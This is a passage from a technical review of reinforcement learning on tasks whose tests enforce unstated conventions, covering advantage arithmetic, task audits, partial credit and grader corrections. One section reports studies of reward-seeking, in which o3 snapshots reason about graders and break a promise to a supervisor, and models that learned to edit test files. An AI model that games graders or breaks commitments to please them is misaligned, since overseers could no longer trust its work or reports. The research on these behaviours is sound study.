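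Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that differences between prompts can never reduce the share of zero-advantage groups below what the average pass rate implies. If a prompt has pass rate p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. This function is convex, so its average over prompts is at least its value at the average p. When they tested Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, 90% of groups of two had no variation in reward, while the average pass rate implied 56%. The model failed every measured attempt on 57.5% of the prompts and passed every one on 22.5%.

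Many of those failures weren't permanent. With groups of four, ordinary training raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, but with groups of eight it reached 81.7%. If the model had been unable to pass more than half the prompts, doubling the group size could hardly have helped so much. A starting accuracy of 25.5% is surprisingly low for a recent 9-billion-parameter model on school problems. Some failures may have been due to the format or length of the answers rather than the arithmetic, but the pass rates don't show whether they were.

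A short run of failures is weak evidence that a task is impossible. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight rollouts in a row 43% of the time, which is why *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calls the set of problems with no success in eight attempts noisy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either always passed or always failed in 512 rollouts. Runs this long are much better evidence, because a model with even a 1% pass rate on a problem would fail all 512 only about 0.6% of the time.

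The most direct evidence on hidden conventions comes from the audit of SWE-Gym. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at tasks it had failed eight times. The tasks it then solved at least once mostly had sound tests; 34% had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 79% of the tasks that stayed unsolved.

### How common uniform groups are, and whether they hold training back

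In Xin's data, all rollouts in a group received the same reward in 67.0% of groups under the strictest grader and 64.8% under the other three. If every rollout had the same average chance of passing, only 9% to 10% of groups would be uniform. Differences in strictness among the four graders account for only about two percentage points, but this comparison can't detect the effect of requirements they all impose.

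Agent training also produces uniform groups. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that 42% of groups were uniform on average, with a range from 10% to 90% between training iterations. The share drifted downward as the model began to succeed at tasks it had previously always failed.

Zhang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between all-fail problems and relative test scores, but this does not establish whether failed groups hinder training, partly because of how they calculated the scores. At each checkpoint, they divided the scores of both GRPO versions by the higher one. The better version therefore always scores 1, and the correlation largely reflects the fact that the worse version also fails more problems. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the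 same number of separate runs.

Changing the share of failed problems is a better test than observing it. The AERO method changes it by directing extra rollouts to these problems. The table shows the share during training and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks afterwards.

| Method | All-fail share, 1.5B | Test score, 1.5B | All-fail share, 7B | Test score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
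| GRPO | 33.6% | 34.0 | 24.4% | 46.9 |
| DAPO | 34.5% | 34.1 | 24.9% | 47.5 |
| AERO | 26.1% | 34.5 | 17.8% | 48.0 |

With extra rollouts, AERO had about a quarter fewer failed problems than GRPO, but its scores were only 0.5 and 1.1 points higher. The smaller difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and the larger one is borderline (p = 0.05). AERO also changes which rollouts enter the update and trains on far fewer of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of failed groups, but it does suggest that the effect is much smaller than a correlation of −0.86 might lead one to expect.

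### What training logs reveal and hide

When a typical log shows eight zero rewards for a group, the model may be unable to do the task, or it may have done the task eight times without ever meeting an unstated requirement. In three training runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that every rollout failed in 20.7% of groups. Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes made up 28% of the training set but 69% of these groups. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, similarly found far more low-quality tasks among those a model never solved than among those it often solved. Its low-quality tasks include those with unclear instructions as well as those whose tests do not fit the instruction.

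One SWE-Gym task is to make a function in the moto library return its results in pages, but the tests require the same change to a second function that the task description never mentions. Of 40 rollouts, 30 failed only the second function's test, yet they received the same zero reward as rollouts that had achieved nothing. One rollout passed, so the log shows four failed groups and one group with what looks like a rare success on a very hard task.

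An unstated requirement can put success out of reach, but trainers tend to attribute the resulting failures to the task's difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes a model that should have been writing multi-line code edits but ended up producing four tokens, and attributes the collapse to a task with almost no reachable successes. That may be correct, but once a model has stopped writing real solutions, its later rollouts can no longer show whether the task was too hard or the grader enforced an unstated requirement.

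A mixed group is easier to misread, because it looks like a useful task of moderate difficulty. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes running a few rollouts on each prompt, then giving the rest to prompts with intermediate pass rates, where rewards vary most. If the model always solves a task but matches its hidden convention half the time, its rewards have the highest possible variance. A selection rule of this kind would give that task more rollouts, even though the model has nothing left to learn about solving it.

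An issue in the pandas library asks for a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but it doesn't give the wording. The test requires the developers' exact sentences. In one group of eight rollouts, all eight added a warning. Two used the required wording and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the two passes an advantage of 0.75 and the other six an advantage of -0.25. The log shows a pass rate of 25%, which gives no reason to suspect the test.

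To measure how common this is, Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the tests without the suspect checks. They could do this cleanly for 20 tasks that have strict tests but that the model sometimes solved. Without those checks, 30% of the failed rollouts from training on these tasks would have passed. At least one such rollout appeared in 26 of 49 mixed groups and 16 of 36 all-fail groups. So in about half of the mixed groups, the update penalized a rollout that failed only suspect checks. Some of these rollouts may still have been wrong, since the same audit found many wrong patches that pass.

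The test needed results for each check, and one of the three training runs had not stored them. These records are useful even before an audit, because a group whose rollouts fail a single check in the same way is worth inspecting. But a hard edge case can cause the same pattern, so someone still has to compare the check with the task text. Scoring the rollouts again with a similar grader is less informative, since switching between Xin's four graders reversed the sign of any rollout's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

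The rollouts contain information that the rewards omit. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 prompts. They compared failed groups from prompts the model later solved with failed groups from prompts it never solved. On the prompts it later solved, the model had been less certain of its next token early in the response, relative to the response as a whole. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more varied wrong answers within a group also predict better training.

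Neither a model's uncertainty nor agreement among its failed rollouts distinguishes a hard task from a hidden requirement. A model can be uncertain about how to solve a problem and still write the same field name every time. Eight identical rejected answers may be one common mistake or one correct answer in a form the grader does not accept.

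## How models come to pass such tasks, and what the reward then strengthens

A passing reward, like a failing one, gives little information about how the model reached its answer. A rollout that writes the required name may have guessed it by luck, inferred it from the surrounding code, remembered the developers' own fix, written several candidate names at once, or worked out what the hidden tests probably check. The update strengthens both the name and any reasoning that led to it. If the name is a one-off convention, only that reasoning can help on later tasks.

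### Luck and inference from the surroundings

A model could plausibly produce a short string such as `ok` by luck. Training can reinforce such accidents if many tasks share the convention, but not if only one task uses it. Such reinforcement probably occurred when the language detector misclassified OLMo's repetitive English.

Long strings are harder to match by luck. In the pandas task from the SWE-Gym audit, two of eight rollouts reproduced the developers' warning exactly. If a warning has 20 words and a model has an 80% chance of matching each one, it would write the whole warning in 1.2% of rollouts, and only 0.4% of groups of eight would contain two or more matches. In the two pandas rollouts, the model more likely adapted a similar warning elsewhere in the library or recalled the warning from memory. No published training study appears to have sorted matches by cause, so the share due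 to luck is unknown.

Models may match some function names by inferring them from nearby code. The pylint tests import `get_annotation` on the same line as `get_visibility`, and a model that found `get_visibility` in the module could name its own function by analogy. The line also imports `infer_node`, which doesn't follow the pattern, so analogy would not be enough if the fix introduced that function too. Reinforcing this kind of inference would teach something useful, because programmers also have to follow a project's conventions. No one has measured whether training improves a model's guesses at names.

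The closest evidence concerns requirements missing from the prompt but written elsewhere. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open NVIDIA model separately on five data sets, using group-relative advantages. In one data set, the model handles requests inside a simulated company with mail, chat, a calendar and files, and another model scores the outcome against a list of requirements and prohibitions. Mehta and Chen then tested the trained model on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks from a different developer.

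One of these tasks is to send statements to clients with outstanding balances. The instructions mention the company's standard policy but don't include it. The policy is in the inbox and sets a minimum balance. The original model never opened the inbox, assumed standard practice and sent a statement for a balance below the minimum. The trained model read the policy and sent only the correct statement. Across all 600 tasks, the share in which the model opened neither the inbox nor the chat fell from 74% before training to 41% after. The original model passed 27% of the required checks that depended on information found only in those messages, and the trained model passed 68%.

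The habit also carried over from less similar training. A version that Mehta and Chen trained only on questions about PDF documents ignored the inbox and chat in 57% of tasks, down from 72% before training. But it broke at least one of the task's rules in 40% of tasks, up from 35%.

A careful worker would find a policy in the inbox, so it isn't a hidden convention. These results show that group-relative training can strengthen the habit of looking for unstated requirements when the environment contains them, but not that a model can learn to predict a name that exists nowhere in its environment.

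### Recall of the developers' own fix

The clearest case of recall comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning includes the parameter's name, an estimate that it was introduced "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the observation that the code is a development version of 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet. The reasoning continues with a decision to implement it and the prediction "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI concludes that the model had information about Django's release notes, which describe the change.

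The parameter's name therefore came from memory, but the model also used the repository's version number to work out that the parameter was missing. Expecting hidden tests may have given the model a reason to add a parameter nobody had asked for, but a log of rewards would show only that it passed.

This is evidence of recall during an evaluation, when the model's weights no longer change. Release notes are public, so a model can learn them in pretraining, when it learns to predict text and receives no reward for using them. OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-5.2 with its pre-reinforcement-learning version on the same tasks, which it would need to do to show that reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. It also gives the model's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so luck or inference may explain some of the others.

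OpenAI then searched more widely for memorised material by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced details of the fix or the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix when given the task's identification number.

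These probes show what the models have memorised, but not how often they use it on ordinary tasks, which don't directly ask for memorised material. OpenAI does say it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, because they have information needed to pass the underspecified tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim.

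If tasks like the Django one appeared in training, group-relative updates would favour recall. A rollout could pass if the model remembered the parameter name `edit_only`, but would fail if the model solved the issue with a different name. Searching memory for the original change would therefore be more common among passing rollouts than in the group as a whole. What the model learned would transfer to other well-known public repositories, which supply the tasks in collections such as SWE-Gym, but not to private code or newly designed features. This prediction follows from the algebra, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

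### Covering several names and guessing at the tests

A model that doesn't know which name the tests require can supply more than one. It can define a function and two aliases for it, or write the same count under several keys in a JSON file. Suppose three names each have a 5% chance of being the required one. A rollout that writes all three then has a 15% chance of including it. If 10% of rollouts do this and the rest write one of the names, the 10% produce a quarter of all passes, provided both groups solve the task equally often. By the covariance formula, at the running example's solve rate of 60%, training would push toward writing all three names about 40% as strongly as it pushes toward solving the task.

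Unlike any single name, this habit would help on many tasks with one-off conventions. A grader that only runs tests would not penalise unused aliases, so the code would be cluttered but still score well. In the archiving task, though, covering would only partly work. A model could write both versions of each key, but the status field can hold only one value, so the model would still have to choose between `ok` and `success`.

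No published study appears to have measured whether training increases this habit in code. Some task designers guard against it outside coding tasks. For example, in Mehta and Chen's data set of questions about charts, the grader gives no reward to an answer that offers two alternative values.

Their run on written instructions suggests a related adaptation, in which a model avoids anything a strict checker might reject. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the original model failed some items because it used list numbers or bold type that the checker did not accept. After training, the share of answers with unrequested bold type fell from 17.1% to 5.8%. The same caution also hurt performance on an instruction to indent each line further than the last. The trained model often put the lines in a code block, whose unindented markers broke the rule, and its success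 rate on that instruction fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

Explicit reasoning about tests is better documented. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training that speculate about what a grader probably checks and tailor their output to it. It also reports that, on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%.

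In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as illustrations, the model actually met an unstated requirement. It found a grading script in its working environment, so it did not need to guess, and it added an unrelated piece of string-parsing code because the script checked for it. Reinforcing this behaviour would teach the model to search for the grader, which helps only when the model can access it.

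What a model learns from reinforcement depends on how it reasons about the test. Working out what any reasonable test of the request would check will probably lead it to reread the request and catch its own omissions. If it instead tries to guess which arbitrary detail this test's author had in mind, it learns about test authors rather than the task. Pass-or-fail rewards strengthen either kind of reasoning when it leads to a pass.

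### When the tests are hidden but the requirements are stated

Two studies from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, used hidden tests with requirements written by experts. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model changes a real repository according to a newly written specification that gives edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and the behaviour that must stay the same. In the other 700, it has to produce a requested result on a command-line system. The model never sees the tests of the requested behaviour, and its reward is the fraction of them that pass, or zero if it breaks a test of existing behaviour.

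Mehta and Chen also paired expert-written requests with hidden tests in their coding run with Nemotron 3.5 Super, but they rewarded a rollout only if it passed every test. Both studies compared rollouts within a group. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the task before and after training.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 → 64.8 | 86.9 → 92.1 (version 2) |
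| DeepSWE (new features in repositories) | 31.0 → 43.4 | 27.9 → 32.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 → 82.0 | 63.9 → 70.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 → 12.1 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 → 7.6 | – |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0 → 25.0 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 73.3 → 72.8 |

Kimi improved on every benchmark, including four that came out after Surge AI had collected the training data. Some of these benchmarks are small. On SWE-Marathon, for example, Kimi went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. But the improvement pooled over the independent task sets is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Nemotron's gains are less uniform. Its DeepSWE gain has a 95% interval from −0.7 to 9.8 points, and its Terminal-Bench gain shrank to 1.6 points when Mehta and Chen connected the model to its tools through different software.

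Before training, most of Kimi's failed attempts were close to passing. On DeepSWE, the median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests of requested behaviour. One task for the web framework FastAPI listed 20 requirements, including a component with the methods `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The original model wrote both functions but put them outside the component, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them inside the component and passed all 137.

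In both this failure and the pylint one, the tests could not find a function where they expected it. The FastAPI specification stated the location, but the pylint task did not give the name, so a model could not have found it by reading carefully. FastAPI rollouts that put the function in the right place had read the specification more carefully than those that didn't, so rewarding them strengthened careful reading.

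Mehta and colleagues also describe a change in how the model tests its work. One task required default parameter values in both named and anonymous functions. The original model implemented and tested only the anonymous form, so all its tests passed. The trained model began with the named example in the specification and then tried several variants. On SWE-Marathon, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files on a machine with no reference program, so it first wrote a compressor to make its own test files.

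Mehta and colleagues attribute the habit of checking work against the specification to the hidden tests. A model that can't see the tests has to produce its own evidence that its work is correct, and the specification is the best available guide to what the tests will check. In rollouts where the model checks the specification, it catches more errors and earns more reward than in others in the group. The explanation is reasonable, but the examples come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, where we would expect better behaviour.

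Mehta and Chen provide stronger evidence because they counted behaviour over all attempts. On version 2 of SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%. The share in which it ran tests after its last code change rose from 83.9% to 91.9%. On DeepSWE, the original model already wrote its own test or scratch files in 82.6% of attempts, and that share rose only to 85.9%.

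A task from the chat program Element Web shows how a test of this kind can help. Both models looked up authentication settings through a constant in a software library, but in that version of the library the constant held an older name for the entry. The original model ran the existing checks, none of which covered the new settings, and reported success. The trained model wrote a temporary test that used the new name, and the test failed. The model then read the library's code and looked up the entry under both names. This is the closest example in either study of a model covering several names, but the model did so because the library used both, not to hedge against an unknown grader.

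With the same software, Nemotron gained 5.2 points on version 2 of SWE-Bench Pro but nothing on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that checking work against the task's text does not help when the tests require something the text omits, as they do in an estimated 15% of Verified tasks. The benchmarks also differ in their repositories, their programming languages and how familiar the models are with them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

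The studies show that models can learn transferable habits from hidden tests. These habits earn reward partly because the tests are hidden, since a model that could read the tests would have less need to test its own work. The problem therefore seems to be the omitted requirement rather than the hidden tests. Neither study tests this directly, because neither included training on the same tasks with the requirements removed or the tests visible. But in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the checks stayed hidden throughout, and failures became far more common when the instruction didn't state the amount of work required. Adding the missing requirement to SWE-Gym tasks made failures less common.

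Neither study reports an audit of its training tasks for omissions, so it is also uncertain how completely the experts stated their requirements. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee a fair grader. When models audited the scoring criteria of GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark on documents, they judged 49 criteria broken. Removing those and clarifying another 27 raised the measured training gain from 13.8 to 18.6 points.

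### Whether guessing at graders becomes a general habit

The remaining concern is that a model rewarded for guessing what graders reward will do so everywhere, even when its users want something else. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a model that serves its grader acts the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

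To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If R is the share of later solutions that use the style, the measure is

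Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users do not) − logit R(users prefer it, grader does not)

where the logit is again the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Both preferences have to change together, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

The styles were arbitrary, such as single or double quotation marks and loops or a more compact notation for building lists. As with hidden conventions, nothing about the task makes either choice correct. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average preference for the grader over each of the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences between those other authorities changed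 much less. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic agent tasks. According to an earlier OpenAI post, explicit reasoning about graders also became more common over the same run.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

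| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. The main effect, therefore, was that the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The leadership's wish for honesty had little effect when the grader's preference conflicted with it.

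Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the trained version of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. This training rewarded a loophole, so the results concern graders that accept too much.

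None of this evidence isolates the effect of hidden conventions. Højmark and colleagues don't report how many of o3's training tasks omitted a requirement, and they had no comparison run on tasks with complete instructions. Reward-seeking might grow just as much when every requirement is stated, since knowing what earns reward helps under almost any grader.

Theory suggests that the variety of training tasks may matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even a very rare initial tendency to seek reward can come to dominate. The number of environments needed for this follows a roughly straight line when plotted against the initial probability on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several training pipelines. It leads to a similar prediction that, for a fixed amount of computation,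 more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This work doesn't isolate hidden conventions either.

A large collection of one-off conventions is varied in this sense, but that variety alone does not make it worthwhile to guess a grader's unstated requirements. Guessing helps only when someone who knows how test authors work could predict the requirement. Checking the specification also works across environments, and tasks with complete instructions reward it every time. Which habit training strengthens faster would depend on the mix of tasks, which no experiment has varied.

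Reward-seeking may not always grow during training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the invented documents failed to change its behaviour. They needed many revisions before their own method worked reliably. But their evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, so it is still unclear how common the effect is.

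## Which repairs have been tried, and which can make the problem worse

### Finding the faulty tasks

The most obvious repair is to find the tasks with hidden conventions before training starts. Shen and colleagues first had the agent that wrote each SETA task review its own instruction for ambiguity, but the agent assumed its own conventions and consistently missed places where the instruction didn't state them.

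They then added a separate model, the trajectory judge, which starts without the context in which the task was made but has evidence that the author lacked. It receives the instruction, the test code, the terminal logs of the rollouts and the failure rate of each test. When every rollout has failed, the judge labels the task either too hard or flawed, and the pipeline discards only tasks labelled flawed. For the archiving task, the logs show five reports with the key `skipped` where the test requires `skipped_oversized`. The judge can then check the instruction, which mentions skipped projects but never gives the required key.

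The judge labelled 94 tasks (about 2%) as flawed. The share with a hidden convention is probably higher, because the judge examines a task only after every rollout has failed. ProbeAgent's reviewer, which examined drafts that had passed the execution checks, found an unstated requirement in 18% of building rounds.

Because the judge sees a task only when every rollout fails, it can miss tasks with an unstated requirement that some rollouts happen to meet. Suppose a model always solves a task, so a rollout's chance of passing equals the match rate. The table gives the chance that all five rollouts, the number in the archiving example, fail and send the task to the judge. It also gives the share of training groups that would be mixed for the same task, with 16 rollouts per group.

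| Match rate | Chance that the task reaches the judge | Mixed groups in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 15% |
| 5% | 77% | 56% |
| 20% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 3% | nearly 100% |

The judge therefore mainly catches conventions that would have wasted computation and misses most of those that would have influenced what the model learned. Dynamic sampling, which SETA's training also uses, makes this worse because it discards uniform groups and trains the model only on mixed ones. In the SWE-Gym training runs of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, nearly all the mixed groups from flawed tasks came from tasks that the model sometimes solved. A judge that reviewed tasks only after every attempt had failed would have missed nearly all of the flawed tasks' influence on the model.

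SETA also uses pass rates to decide how to make new tasks from old ones. It simplifies tasks that no rollout fully passes, and it moves tasks with a pass rate of up to 50% to another technology at a similar difficulty. A missing field name can put an easy task in either category, and neither change supplies the name. An agent in this stage of the pipeline produced the archiving task's tests and solution.

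Extending the judge to tasks with some passes would require more judge calls, but it would give the judge better evidence, because it could compare passing and failing rollouts. In the pandas task from the SWE-Gym audit, two rollouts passed and four others differed from them only in the wording of a warning. That comparison points to the hidden convention more directly than eight failures would.

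### Changing the task or the grader

A missing requirement is often easy to state once someone has found it. One sentence containing four strings would repair the archiving task. SETA's pipeline instead discards the task, along with nine other items that the instruction specifies well. The best evidence for stating the requirement comes from SWE-Gym, where doing so raised the number of passes in eight attempts by an average of 2.1.

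However, stating requirements fixes only the omissions the writer notices. SWE-Bench Pro's builders added interface specifications, but OpenAI still judged about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks to have overly strict tests or faulty prompts. Some added requirements also give away part of the solution. For example, telling the model that the pylint tests import `get_annotation` also tells it that the developer's fix has a separate function for reading type hints.

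A grader can instead accept any correct answer, whatever its form. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in mathematics in *TinyV*. They found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and when they checked 200 of these answers by hand, they found one mistake. Correct answers were most often rejected because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

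Xu and colleagues also examined the rollouts from training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in training, the rule-based grader marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the two language models did so for only 35%. About three in ten of the groups that the rule-based grader marked entirely wrong therefore contained a correct answer. The share may be lower on other data, because the researchers chose problems with low pass rates, and wrongly rejecting correct answers lowers the pass rate.

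TinyV is a small language model that supplements the rule-based grader by restoring the reward for correct answers the grader rejected. Training with TinyV raised pass rates by up to 10% on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. They also report gains on established benchmarks and faster learning.

Cai and colleagues found less benefit from TinyV in their own experiments. They sent it a random tenth of the rejected answers for a second opinion, which they call an appeal. They also tried a language model as the only grader. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

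| Grader in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Rule-based with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Language model only | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |

Appeals lowered the score in three of the four models. TinyV reversed about a quarter of the verdicts it reviewed, which changed only 2–3% of rejections, so a large gain was unlikely. Some of the reversals may also have been mistakes. Grading with the language model gave worse results than grading with the rules for every model, and left Llama below its starting point. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which accepting wrong answers did far more damage than rejecting correct ones, so a more lenient grader is an improvement only if it accepts few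 wrong answers.

A lenient grader is also harder to build for code than for mathematics. A mathematics grader can check that 1/2 equals 0.5 regardless of how the model got there, but a test cannot call a function without its name. The test's author would have to check the behaviour through something the task does specify, such as the diagrams that pylint draws. If the task specifies nothing suitable, it has to state the function's name.

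Another possibility is to let the agent ask about missing requirements. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 49 tasks built from real customer projects in which the original request left out important rules. One customer wanted each warehouse stack to hold one product type where possible, but didn't mention that different batches of the same product count as mixed. The agent can question a language model that simulates the customer and has the complete information. A result scores 1 if it is as good as the solution the customer accepted, and 0 if it breaks a firm rule.

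Li and colleagues compared eight combinations of model and agent software on 20 of the tasks, under three conditions. Scores were 0.12–0.20 when the agents had only the request and the data, 0.29–0.60 when they could also ask questions, and 0.45–0.79 when they had all the information from the start. Asking questions closed 39–76% of the gap between the first and last conditions, but 60–69% of the questions matched none of the missing requirements that the agents uncovered by asking.

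Partial answers helped much less than a full set. In a smaller test on four tasks, an agent using GPT-6-Astra scored an average of 0.06 with none of the answers, 0.35 with half and 0.87 with all of them. The last quarter of the answers produced half the gain. The archiving test is similarly all-or-nothing.

FDE-Bench only evaluates agents, so it doesn't show what would happen if agents could ask questions during training. Such training would also need a person or model to supply the missing information, and finding that information takes the same audit as adding it to the task text. It is worth teaching agents to ask about requirements that a user really has, but a user who wants type hints in a diagram is unlikely to care what the function is called.

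### Giving credit for each test

Partial credit changes the reward but not the task or its tests. Shen and colleagues report that SETA's reward, the fraction of tests passed plus 0.2 for passing all of them, raised the share of tasks with meaningful variation in reward from 49% to 86%.

The archiving task shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose it has 12 tests, two of which enforce the hidden strings. In a group of 16 rollouts, one solves the task and matches the strings, nine solve it without matching them, and six do neither and pass five tests each. The mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.236, which gives the following advantages.

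| Rollouts | Tests passed | Advantage, pass or fail | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solved and matched | 12 | +3.87 | +2.12 |
| 9 solved, did not match | 10 | −0.26 | +0.56 |
| 6 did neither | 5 | −0.26 | −1.20 |

Partial credit turns the penalty on the nine correct solutions into a reward. Measured by total advantages in this group, pass-or-fail rewards reinforce matching 2.5 times as strongly as solving, whereas partial credit reinforces solving 3.4 times as strongly as matching. This is a large improvement for a model that is still learning the task.

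The benefit disappears once the model can solve the task. If all 16 rollouts pass the ten fair tests, only the hidden strings can make their rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies this difference, however small. If one rollout matches the strings and the other fifteen don't, the advantages are +3.87 and −0.26, the same as under pass-or-fail rewards.

Partial credit can even train the model toward the convention when pass-or-fail grading would not. One of the two strict tests needs only a single hidden string, the `.zip` at the end of each archive's name. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a rollout writes each required string with probability 1/5. Only 2.5% of groups of 16 would contain a rollout with all four strings, so the model would almost never learn from this task under pass-or-fail grading. But 97% of groups would contain at least one rollout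 with `.zip`. If three rollouts write it and pass 11 tests while the other thirteen pass ten, the three each get an advantage of +2.08 and the others get −0.48. This trains the model to make an arbitrary choice, whereas pass-or-fail grading would have taught it nothing from the same group.

The 1/5 is only an assumption, and all five GPT-5.4 rollouts left `.zip` out. Whatever the actual fraction, a convention made of several strings is hard to match all at once, and separate tests let a model learn it in steps. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would limit the damage, because a difference of one test in twelve would then produce advantages of only +0.07 and −0.02.

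The increase from 49% to 86% therefore includes any variation that hidden strings cause. Shen and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that every test must check a stated goal, and they rely on self-review and the judge to remove tests that don't. But self-review missed this kind of fault, and the judge examines only tasks that every rollout fails. Partial credit is safest after an audit of individual tests, such as the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues did on SWE-Gym.

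### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai and colleagues leave the grader's verdicts as they are and adjust the update. They describe the grader by two error rates: ρ₀, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and ρ₁, the share of correct answers it rejects. Their backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with an estimate of the true reward:

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If the errors are random and the rates are right, the corrected reward r̂ equals the true reward on average. The forward correction needs only ρ₁, the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers. It multiplies the update for an accepted rollout by ρ₁ and the update for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1. With ρ₁ = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer has a negative average weight, which shifts probability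 from wrong answers to correct ones.

Cai and colleagues use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation, because GRPO's usual normalization would cancel both corrections. The forward version does not subtract the group mean either.

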